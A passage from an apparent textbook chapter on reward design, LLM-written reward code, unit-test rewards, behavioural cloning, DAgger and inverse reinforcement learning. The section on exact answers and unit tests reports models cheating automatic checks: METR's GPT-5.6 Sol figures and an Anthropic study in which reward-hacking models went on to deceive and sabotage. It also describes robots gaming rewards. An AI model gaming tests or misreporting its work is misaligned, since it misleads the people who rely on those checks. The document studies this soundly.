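Under one participant's reward, the best policy depends on how far the food is from the water. The agent gets −0.05 when it is both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it is only one of these, and 1 when it is neither. If it stays at the water and drinks, it is hungry but hardly ever thirsty, so it earns nearly 0.5 per step. If the food is 3 steps away, the agent does better by going there, eating until it is thirsty and returning to drink, which earns roughly 0.6 per step on average. If the food is 9 steps away, that average falls to about 0.4, because the agent spends more time walking and often has to turn back. The best policy is then to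 stay at the water and never eat.

Booth and colleagues traced many such errors to how participants thought about reward. Most (83%) ranked the four situations from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. A sensible ranking can still produce a wrong reward, because training maximises the total over time and an agent can collect the reward for a moderately good situation 200 times. Only 30% of the participants mentioned something to this effect.

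The participants also tended to fit their rewards to one training algorithm. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded an earlier reward that did clearly better with some standard algorithm. Training settings also mattered in a separate experiment with 5,196 reward functions. When the researchers changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking of the functions was almost uncorrelated with the old one (rank correlation 0.07). A reward that works in one laboratory may therefore fail in another that uses different settings.

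The study covers a single toy problem, and participants had only an hour. With more time, some would probably have found their mistakes. But real tasks have many more than four numbers to choose, and they rarely come with an agreed measure of success to test against. Also, 97% of participants shaped the reward, though they had little need to, since every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain reward of 1 for not being hungry.

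### Reward code written by language models

Language models can write programs, so they can also take over the trial and error. Eureka, an influential system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues published in 2023, gives a language model a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, and the model writes several candidate reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each candidate and measures how well the policy completes the task. It returns the best candidate to the language model with statistics on each term of the reward. The model revises the reward function, and the process repeats. According to Lee and colleagues, rewards written by such methods match or surpass those written by human experts on standard movement and manipulation tasks.

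Eureka still needs a person to define how task completion is measured, because it uses that measure to choose between candidate rewards. If the measure omits a requirement, the search doesn't select for it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that was supposed to walk to a package and push it gently to a target, but threw it there when trained with Eureka's reward. The statistics looked good because the package arrived, and the language model had no information about how it got there.

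The Reward Design Agent, a system by Lee and colleagues, adds a visual check. A vision-language model, which processes images or video together with text, first divides the instruction into subtasks. After each round of training, it uses videos of the policies to score each subtask from 0 to 1 and describe what went wrong. The system uses the scores to choose the best candidate and the descriptions to revise the code.

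In one round the robot moved the box by leaning on it with its upper body. The existing reward for hand contact averaged the values for the left and right hands, so one hand alone could earn half of it. The revised code multiplied the reward for forward movement by the minimum of the two values, which is 0 unless both hands touch the box. Over the following rounds, the rating for how well the robot followed the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

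On four humanoid tasks, the average rating was 0.70 for the Reward Design Agent, 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for rewards written by people. The Reward Design Agent completed the tasks slightly less often than Eureka, with a success rate of 0.42. On 12 shorter tabletop tasks the two systems were close, at 0.95 and 0.87, perhaps because there are fewer wrong ways to do a short task such as picking up a cube.

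Another language model, GPT-4.1, produced these ratings from five videos of each policy, with no human raters. The Reward Design Agent also selects its rewards using a vision-language model's assessment of videos, so the test favours what the system optimises. The thrown-package example is persuasive, but the size of the advantage is less certain.

The search also takes a lot of compute, since each run requires training 20 policies for a tabletop task and 40 for a humanoid one. The generated rewards can also have the same flaw as earlier ones. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it, much as Popov and colleagues' agent had held on to its brick.

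CoRe, the system by Ni and colleagues, avoids training a policy for every candidate. It first collects pairs of short clips and asks a vision-language model which clip in each pair is better. Each candidate reward function then scores the same clips. The system keeps the candidate that agrees with the labels most often:

agreement = (pairs in which the preferred clip has the higher total reward) / (all labelled pairs).

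Suppose one clip shows a brick lying upside down and the other shows a brick held just above its place. A reward based on the height of the bottom face might favour the upside-down brick and lose a point. This check takes little computing, but it can find a fault only if a clip in the collection shows that fault.

CoRe also trains a neural network on the clips and adds its output to the written reward, to cover what the code can't express. On seven simulated tasks with rigid objects, CoRe had an average success rate of 99.0%, compared with 75.5% for Eureka and 99.3% for the dense rewards supplied with the benchmark. CoRe and Eureka both used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, to write the code, so a stronger model might narrow the gap between them.

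CoRe did better with both halves together than with either alone. On the hammer task, the written reward alone reached 54.0%, the network alone 49.3%, and the two together 98.0%. On three tasks with cloth, rope and water, the network alone did better than the code alone. A short list of coordinates can describe a block but not a folded cloth, so it is hard to write code that recognizes a folded cloth even inside a simulator.

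The hammer task also shows that these success rates don't measure how the robot did the task. Agents given a plain reward for driving in the nail succeeded in about 60% of trials, but Ni and colleagues report that these agents struck with the handle. The benchmark counts this as success. CoRe's 98.0% comes from the same test, so we can't tell from that figure alone which end of the hammer the robot used.

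### Exact answers and unit tests

For a math problem, the reward program finds the final answer in the model's output, converts it to a standard form so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal, and gives 1 if it matches the stored answer. For code, the program runs unit tests, short programs that call the new code with a chosen input and compare the result with the expected output. Researchers often call these verifiable rewards. These rewards take little compute and don't require judging whether the text looks convincing.

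A test covers only what its author thought to check. Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts a list, and the only test checks that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3]. A function that always returns [1, 2, 3] passes. Testing on a hundred random lists would catch this, but not a function that sorts correctly and also deletes a file. Checking for an exact answer has a similar weakness. If a question has four options, a model that guesses earns an average reward of 0.25, and training also reinforces whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess.

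Tests can be too strict as well. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in real software, and tests are used to check the fix. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions for 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many working programs.

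OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing, so the rate for all 500 is probably lower. The audit is also likely to miss tests that are too lenient, because tasks with such tests tend to look solved.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another collection, SWE-bench Pro. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The research organisation Epoch AI now also labels the older collection "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

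These collections are for measuring models, but developers can also use tasks of the same form for training, where a faulty test becomes a faulty reward. If a working program earns 0, training makes the model less likely to write it again. The model may instead learn to guess the details the test writer had in mind. Careful review by six engineers is a lot of work for 138 tasks, and would be even more for a large training set.

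Lenient tests become a bigger problem as models get better at finding the gaps in them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it reported a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust, but a difference this large means that the model often passed the automatic checks without doing the task as intended. If those checks were the reward in training, the cheating would have earned full reward.

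The effects may also extend beyond the tests. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also misbehaved in other situations, including by deceiving people and sabotaging work, although nobody had trained them to do so.

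## Copying demonstrations

A person may be able to do a task even when nobody can write a reward for it. An operator can steer the robot arm by remote control to put the red block on the blue plate fifty times, while a computer records the camera images and her commands. Behavioural cloning trains a policy on such recordings by supervised learning, with the observation as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer.

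### The loss and what it leaves out

If each demonstration lasts 20 seconds and the arm receives 50 commands per second, the recordings contain N = 50,000 pairs of an observation oᵢ and an action aᵢ. The policy assigns a probability π(a | o) to each possible action, and training minimises

L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ).

This is the same loss as for the photograph classifier, with actions in place of labels. For continuous actions, such as joint angles, a common alternative is the squared difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. Language models get their first training in much the same way. The text so far is the observation, and the next token in a human-written document is the action to copy.

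The loss contains no reward, and training doesn't produce one. If the operator habitually pauses above the plate, copying the pause lowers the policy's loss just as copying the release does. The policy's probabilities measure how closely a movement resembles the operator's, so an attempt that reaches the plate by an unusual route may get a lower probability than one that follows the usual route and narrowly misses. Inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation start from the same recordings but learn a function that scores behaviour.

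### How small errors add up

A policy's action changes what the cameras show next, whereas a wrong answer from the photograph classifier has no effect on the next photograph. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left of every path in the recordings, the policy has no example for that position, so its next command is less reliable and the drift may grow. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

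Take a policy that makes an error with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the demonstrator also met. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first error. After t steps it is still on course with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ, so over T steps the expected number of steps off course is

Σₜ₌₁ᵀ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] = T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ)/ε.

If a policy has a 1% chance of error at each step and never recovers from an error, it spends about 37 of 100 steps off course on average, compared with 1 if each error affects only one step.

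| Steps in the task | Chance of error per step | Steps off course if each error costs one step | Steps off course if the policy never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 37.2 |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 114.3 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the time off course. If the error rate is ε per step, the chance of being off course at step t is at most tε, so the expected number of steps off course in a task of T steps is at most εT(T + 1)/2. By Ross and Bagnell's theorem, if each step has a cost between 0 and 1, the clone's expected total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε.

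Some problems do show this quadratic growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous prediction. By his formula, a 1% error rate leads to about 29 mistakes in 100 items. A policy that recovers quickly from mistakes would do much better, but skilled operators rarely drift off course, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering.

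### Corrections on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the missing examples:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run this policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert which action is right in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train again and return to step 2.

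After a few rounds, the data include images of a gripper that has drifted left, together with the command that brings it back. In early rounds, the expert can also control some steps, because a poor policy would otherwise spend much of its time in situations that a better one never reaches.

Under some technical conditions, the extra cost is then at most about uTε, plus a constant. Here u is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert needs 3 steps to recover, the example with 100 steps and a 1% error rate gives 3 steps instead of 37. But if a bad push sends the block off the table and out of reach, the expert can't recover either, so u can be as large as the number of steps left, and the guarantee is no better than for plain cloning. The ε in this bound also covers the awkward situations the learner got into, so it may be higher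 than the error rate on clean demonstrations.

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) gives the example of a road along the edge of a cliff. A policy that drives straight over the edge may have a low error rate, because from then on the expert always gives the same advice, which is easy to copy. Avoiding this requires information about how bad each mistake is, which the demonstrations don't contain.

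The method is also demanding for the expert, who has to give the right action for situations that someone else's driving produced. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found that to match their own method, DAgger needed hundreds of expert queries on MountainCar, a simple task of driving up a hill, and tens of thousands on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They also point out that a human driver can't safely be put into every dangerous situation a half-trained policy might create. In a common variant used in robotics, an operator watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong, and these takeovers become new demonstrations.

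### When the length of the task stops mattering

The quadratic bound was long the standard argument for collecting corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary cloning can do much better than this bound suggests. They used the logarithmic loss given above. Summed over a demonstration, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would choose that whole sequence of actions in the situations recorded. This allowed them to bound the difference between complete runs of the policy and complete runs of the expert. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, the clone's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most a constant times

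R · log|Π| / n.

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the highest total reward an episode can give, and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. The length T does not appear.

The two results are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Ross and Bagnell fix the error rate per step as the task gets longer. At a rate of 1%, 63% of 100-step runs contain an error, and longer runs are more likely to contain one. Foster and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, and under their conditions the error rate per step falls enough to make up for the extra steps.

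The result depends on several conditions:

- The total reward must have a limit that doesn't depend on length, such as 1 for a block on the plate. If every step can add up to 1, the bound grows in proportion to T, which is still better than T².
- One policy must serve for all steps. If training fits a separate policy for each step, another factor of T returns.
- The set of possible policies must include the expert's own.
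- The expert must be deterministic. For experts who choose partly at random, quadratic growth is in general unavoidable when every step carries a reward.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, methods like DAgger can't improve on cloning with this loss. They then cloned experts in a simulated walking task and the Atari game BeamRider, using episodes of different lengths. With rewards scaled to make the lengths comparable, the gap between clone and expert stayed the same in the walking task and shrank slightly in BeamRider as episodes got longer.

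Robot arms often don't meet these conditions. Their commands are continuous numbers, so a learned policy almost never matches the expert's commands exactly, and the outcome depends on whether the errors grow. An error of 0.1 mm that grows by 5% per step is 13 mm after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for smooth, simple policies the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable and the expert is well behaved. This is a worst-case result, and errors did not grow this way in the walking task, which also has continuous actions.

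*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore looks for remedies outside the learning algorithm. One is to have the policy choose a short series of actions and carry them all out before using a new observation. The other is to collect demonstrations that cover more than the expert's usual path. Rounding the commands to a fixed set of values makes the actions discrete, but then the rounding errors accumulate. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), the total error of a broad class of cloning methods can't in general grow more slowly than the task length times the sum of the statistical and rounding errors.

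Experts also make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu et al., 2026) models an expert who follows a good policy but at each step acts at random with probability η. If η is 5%, only 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations are free of random actions, and only 0.0035% of 200-step ones. The number of demonstrations cloning needs to match the good policy grows exponentially with their length, even if the learner knows η and the distribution of the random actions. If the learner can query the expert in states the learner itself reaches, the number grows only polynomially.

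Sriraman and colleagues tested this on language models. A student model wrote answers to school maths problems, and a teacher model supplied probabilities for each token. This did about as well as cloning the teacher's answers when the teacher was clean, and much better when the teacher was deliberately made noisy. The case for DAgger therefore depends less on the length of the task and more on how clean the demonstrations are and whether the policy can represent what the expert does.

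### Causal confusion

More information in the observation can make a cloned policy worse. De Haan and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images of the road and the dashboard can predict braking well from the light alone, because the light is on during almost all the braking in the recordings. But when a policy that relies on the light drives the car, it never starts braking, because the light comes on only after it brakes. A second policy, trained on the same images with the dashboard covered, has to base its braking on whether a pedestrian is in front of the car, and it drives well. Relying on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it is called causal confusion.

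De Haan and colleagues ran experiments with the same structure as the car example. In three Atari games, they printed a number for the player's previous action on the screen. In MountainCar and Hopper, they added the previous action to the list of numbers the policy received. They compared policies trained with this extra information to policies that had the same architecture and demonstrations but no information about the previous action. All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings kept out of training. When the policies controlled the game or robot, those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, the policy with the extra number predicted the expert's actions more accurately but scored lower.

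They also cite an experiment in simulated driving by Wang and others, who trained one policy with the car's past positions and one without.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

De Haan and colleagues attribute this result to causal confusion, although Wang and the others did not. The collision counts also varied widely. The Atari experiments are better evidence because the researchers controlled exactly what they added to the image.

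Frame stacking can cause the same problem, because several images in a row show what the arm has just been doing. Suppose in 950 of the 1,000 steps in a demonstration, the operator's command is the same as the one before. A policy that repeats the last command is right 95% of the time, but it is wrong whenever the arm has to start moving, close the gripper or let go. With this policy, an arm that starts at rest never moves. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread.

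Each additional input is another one that a cloned policy could use in place of the real cause of the expert's actions. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ sets of inputs the expert might be using. De Haan and colleagues compressed each image of Pong to 30 numbers, which still leaves about a billion sets. They trained one network that could work with any of the inputs hidden, then ran it with different inputs hidden to find which ones mattered. On MountainCar and Hopper, this took only tens of episodes. But the search compared the total rewards of these episodes, so it needed the reward function that cloning is meant to avoid. Asking the expert instead of using rewards worked on those two tasks but not on the Atari games.

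*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs neither a reward nor further help from the expert. The method finds inputs that don't influence the expert, but it only works if the state in which each demonstration starts can be chosen. The paper tests it on balancing a pole on a cart and on a simple simulated arm, both far easier than a kitchen seen through cameras.

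Causal confusion doesn't show up in prediction error, so someone has to run the policy and judge whether it did the task. Cloning removes the need for a reward during training, but the designer still has to recognise success when testing the result.

### Demonstrators who see more than the robot

Cloning also goes wrong if the demonstrator uses information the policy doesn't get. An operator standing beside the table can see the last few millimetres between the block and the plate, which the overhead camera misses, so she releases the block at the right moment. From a single camera image, the policy can at best reproduce how often she let go when the image looked similar.

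The same gap is common in simulation, where researchers first train an expert that has access to the full state and then train a policy on camera images to copy it. The expert is easier to train because it doesn't have to interpret images. One well-known failure of this method, described in *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025), is that the expert never acts just to gather information. Suppose the block is in one of two closed drawers. The expert knows which one and always opens it directly. Both cases look the same to the policy at the start, so it picks the right drawer about half the time. If it opens the empty one, it has no demonstration of what to do next, since the expert never opened an empty drawer. DAgger can supply that demonstration, but it can't teach the policy to look for clues before choosing, because the expert has no reason to do so.

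Song and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning from images on simulated walking and running. Copying an expert was competitive when the body's movements were predictable, but became less so as they added random noise to the motors. They sometimes got a better policy by copying an expert trained with extra motor noise, even though the final policy didn't face that noise.

### The demonstrator's skill as a ceiling

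The guarantees for cloning compare the clone with the expert, and Foster and colleagues don't assume that the expert is good. A clone of a slow operator will also be slow. It may avoid some of the operator's random slips by always choosing the most likely action, but it doesn't discover a better way to do the task.

Some tasks have no expert to copy. A remote operator may not be able to react fast enough or coordinate all the joints of a robot whose body differs from hers, and nobody can demonstrate a proof that has not been found. Behavioural cloning also requires a record of the expert's actions. A video of a person putting a block on a plate by hand shows what the result should look like, but contains no commands for the robot's joints.

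Even so, copying is the main method in current robotics. Gumbsch and colleagues write in 2026 that the most advanced systems rely largely on supervised learning from demonstrations, because remote-control recordings are usually easier to obtain than rewards. They also write that the quality and number of the recordings limit how well these systems work.

### Learning from practice with π∗0.6

The robotics company Physical Intelligence trains vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot commands. The training data for its π0.6 family include tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that also learns from its own attempts. The researchers wanted it to correct the mistakes it makes in use and to become faster and more reliable than a person operating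 the robot remotely.

Operators' corrections were not enough for this. Amin and colleagues report that an operator who takes over disrupts the robot's work, that even experts correct it inconsistently, and that corrections do little to improve qualities such as overall speed. The robot's own attempts contain useful information about these qualities, but they mix good actions with bad ones, and plain cloning would copy both. The researchers therefore trained a value function to distinguish good actions from bad ones, as part of their method, RECAP.

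RECAP uses the same reward for every task. Each step before the end costs 1, the last step of a successful episode costs nothing, and a failed episode ends with a large penalty. People watch the episodes and label them as successes or failures. The value function V is a network that receives the images and the instruction and predicts the total reward from that point on. In a successful episode, this is roughly minus the number of steps remaining. The advantage of an action compares this prediction with what happened over the next N steps:

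A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ).

Suppose the value function predicts that 300 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 230. The advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the second prediction is 290 instead, the advantage is −40, perhaps because the robot dropped something and had to pick it up again.

The training program then adds a short text to the model's input, which marks the advantage as positive or negative depending on whether it is above a threshold for that task. It always marks human corrections as positive. The model is still trained by supervised learning on all the recorded actions, good and bad, but their inputs carry different marks. In use, the input always has the positive mark, so the model produces the kind of action that was associated with better progress. The researchers can repeat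 the cycle of practice, labelling and training.

Amin and colleagues tested the method on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. On espresso and a varied set of laundry, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, the success rate was already near its maximum before practice, but the number folded per hour rose by 50% over two rounds. In another test, the robot often folded a shirt with its collar the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

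These gains are relative to a model that used a value function in its first training and then copied demonstrations of the specific task. They therefore don't measure the difference between RECAP and plain cloning, and the high starting point on T-shirts doesn't show what cloning alone can do. RECAP also had extra data from practice, but that data alone doesn't explain the improvement, because two other reinforcement learning methods trained on the same data fell far short of RECAP.

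The system still depends on people to label each episode, step in when needed and reset the scene. The success label is a reward that a person assigns by eye. Researchers are trying to automate that judgement with general robot reward models. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys these models.

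## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

A policy cloned from the operator's demonstrations reproduces her movements, which may be of little use if the plate is somewhere she never put it or the robot has a different arm, though her goal would still apply. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover that goal by looking for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a policy on the inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that a reward function is usually a shorter and more robust description of a task than a policy is. They add that researchers often prefer to learn a reward when an agent has to outperform people, work in new environments or be interpretable.

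This takes more computation than cloning. To test whether a reward explains the operator's behaviour, the algorithm has to compute what someone with that reward would do, which requires a model of the environment or many trials in it.

### Matching features

Early methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers describing the state:

R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … = θ·φ(s).

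The designer chooses the features φ, and the algorithm looks for the weights θ. The expected return of a policy π is then θ·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗφ(sₜ)] is the discounted total of each feature, averaged over the policy's trajectories.

In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed how to use this without knowing the weights. If a policy has the same feature totals as the demonstrator, it earns the same expected return whatever the weights are. Their algorithm brings the totals together step by step:

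1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature totals from the recordings.
2. Find weights, with θ no longer than 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Train a policy on those weights and measure its feature totals.
4. Go back to step 2 until the margin is small.

Suppose that in 50 demonstrations the block ends up on the plate 48 times and a glass tips over once. With each feature counted once at the end of an episode, the operator's totals are 0.96 for the plate and 0.02 for the glass. An untrained policy has totals of 0 and 0.10. Weights of 0.997 and −0.083 give the widest margin between the two, so nearly all the reward is for the plate. A policy trained on this reward might take a shortcut past the glass, with totals of 0.99 and 0.30. In the next round the weights become 0.198 and −0.980, which makes the penalty for tipping the glass about five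 times the reward for getting the block onto the plate. With these weights, a slower route that reaches the plate 95% of the time and never touches the glass scores 0.188, compared with −0.098 for the shortcut.

Nobody had to choose the size of the penalty for the glass, which was the hard part of adding one by hand, but someone still had to include the glass among the features. If the plate were the only feature, no choice of weights could penalise the shortcut, so the omission problem would remain.

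Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, point out two limits of Abbeel and Ng's method. The resulting policy matches the demonstrator but doesn't surpass her, and it can do arbitrarily badly in an environment that has the same reward but responds differently to actions.

### Maximum entropy

Many different ways of behaving have the same average features, and real demonstrators don't always choose the best action. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues addressed both problems by choosing, among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's features, the one with the highest entropy. This is the distribution that adds the fewest assumptions beyond the match. In an environment without chance, it has the form

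P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Σ exp(θ·f(τ′)),

where f(τ) is the sum of the features along trajectory τ, and the sum in the denominator runs over all possible trajectories τ′. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.72 times as likely. Researchers call a demonstrator who behaves like this noisily rational, or Boltzmann rational.

The algorithm fits θ by making the demonstrations as probable as possible. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change θ, is

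(average features in the demonstrations) − (average features expected under the current θ).

A feature's weight rises if the operator produces that feature more often than the current reward predicts, and falls if she produces it less often.

Suppose the operator's 50 demonstrations consist of 47 careful placements, one placement that tips the glass and two dropped blocks, and that no other trajectories are possible. A careful placement is 23.5 times as common as a drop, so the weight for the plate is ln 23.5 = 3.16. It is 47 times as common as a placement that tips the glass, so the weight for the glass is −ln 47 = −3.85. A policy that maximises this reward always makes the careful placement, so it does better than the operator.

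The sizes of these weights depend on how often the operator lapsed. If she had tipped the glass four times and made 44 careful placements, the weight for the glass would be only −2.40. That penalty would be reasonable if she tipped the glass because she didn't much mind, but too small if she tipped it because she couldn't see it from where she stood.

The sum over all trajectories is the practical obstacle. According to Tucker and colleagues, the original algorithm needed a finite set of states, known dynamics and a reward that was linear in the features. Guided cost learning, published in 2016, was the first method to remove all three restrictions.

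### Adversarial imitation

That method turned out to be closely related to generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, applies the same idea to demonstrations. One network, the discriminator, receives a state and an action and outputs the probability D that they came from the demonstrator instead of the learner. The policy is the other network. Training alternates between them:

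1. Run the policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator to separate these from the demonstrations.
3. Train the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward that is higher where D is higher, such as log D.

Unlike in plain cloning, the policy acts in the environment during training, so it gets feedback on the situations its own errors lead to. The discriminator can learn its own features, so nobody has to list them.

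However, the discriminator is a poor reward to keep after training. Suppose that in some state the demonstrator lets go of the block with probability 0.8 and the learner with probability 0.2, and that both reach this state equally often. The ideal discriminator gives letting go a D of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. Once the learner also lets go with probability 0.8, training has succeeded, but D is 0.5 for both letting go and holding on, so the final discriminator no longer favours either action.

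Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), published by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine and presented in 2018, changes the form of the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)).

Here π(a | s) is the learner's probability of taking action a in state s, and f is the function to learn. In the example, D for letting go is 0.8 when π is 0.2, and 0.5 when π is 0.8. In both cases exp f is 0.8, so f stays at ln 0.8 = −0.22 while the learner improves. For holding on, f is ln 0.2 = −1.61, so f is still higher for letting go when training ends.

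But Tucker and colleagues note that, at the optimum, f equals the advantage function of the optimal policy. An action's advantage is its expected return minus the state's expected return, so it depends on how the environment responds as well as on the reward. Fu, Luo and Levine therefore split f into a reward term and a potential-based shaping term. They proved that the reward term can carry over to new dynamics under conditions that include a deterministic environment and a reward that depends only on the state.

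### One behaviour, many rewards

Even unlimited demonstrations may leave the reward undetermined. Suppose the block can be in only three states: on the table, in the gripper above the plate, and on the plate. The robot can move it one state forward or back, or leave it where it is. The episode ends when the block is on the plate, and γ is 0.9. The operator always moves the block forward, which is optimal under each of the following three rewards.

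| Move | Reward A | Zero reward | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the table | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Table to gripper | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Stay in the gripper | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Gripper to table | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Gripper to plate | 1 | 0 | −9 |

Under the zero reward, every policy earns 0, so whatever the operator does is optimal. Reward B is reward A plus a potential-based term, with a potential of 10 for the gripper and 0 elsewhere, although it looks as if it came from someone who likes lifting blocks and hates putting them on plates. Going straight to the plate earns 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 under B, the same as under A, and holding the block forever earns 0 under both.

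Demonstrations reveal more about the reward when the operator sometimes makes mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(βA⋆(s, a)), where A⋆ is the optimal advantage and a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 10 and the block in the gripper, under either reward A or reward B she places it 66% of the time, keeps holding it 24% of the time and takes it back 10% of the time. Under the zero reward, she chooses each action a third of the time. Her mistakes can therefore rule out the zero reward, but no amount of data from this table can distinguish A from B.

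Whether that matters depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out which changes to a reward each kind of data leaves undetected, even in unlimited amounts, and which uses of the reward those changes affect. The main results for demonstrations follow.

| What the algorithm learns from | Changes to the reward that it can't detect |
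|---|---|
| An optimal policy that sometimes takes each of the optimal actions | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| A noisily rational policy | Potential-based terms, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average |
| Trajectories from a noisily rational policy | The same changes, and any change to rewards for transitions that never occur |

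All of these changes are harmless if the purpose is to train an optimal policy and use it in the same environment, but they can matter for other purposes, such as finding the expected return from a state. The expected return from the gripper state is 1 under reward A and −9 under reward B.

The difference between the two rewards can also matter when the discount factor changes. If a robot trains on reward B with γ = 0.8, placing the block it is holding earns −9, while holding it forever earns −1/(1 − 0.8) = −5. The robot therefore never lets go, whereas under reward A it would still put the block on the plate.

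New environments are a more serious problem, because the main reason to infer a reward was to carry the goal over to them. Suppose when the robot lets go, the block lands on the plate with probability 0.9 and otherwise slides off. One reward gives 1 for landing and 0 for sliding off. Another gives 0 for landing and 9 for sliding off. Both average 0.9, so they lead to the same behaviour. On a slippery plate where the block lands only half the time, letting go is worth 0.5 under the first reward and 4.5 under the second. If the robot could instead do something worth 1, it would do that under the first reward but let go under the second.

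Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an action's outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, the action's average reward in the new environment could be any number and still be consistent with the data. The proof requires rewards that can depend on the next state, as in the slippery plate example. Restricting rewards to depend only on the current state and action removes this particular problem, because reward cannot then be shifted between outcomes. Demonstrations from several environments may also narrow the set of possible rewards.

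These theorems assume that the demonstrator is optimal or noisily rational in the way the algorithm models. Skalse and colleagues say that people rarely fit either description perfectly.

### Goals and irrationality

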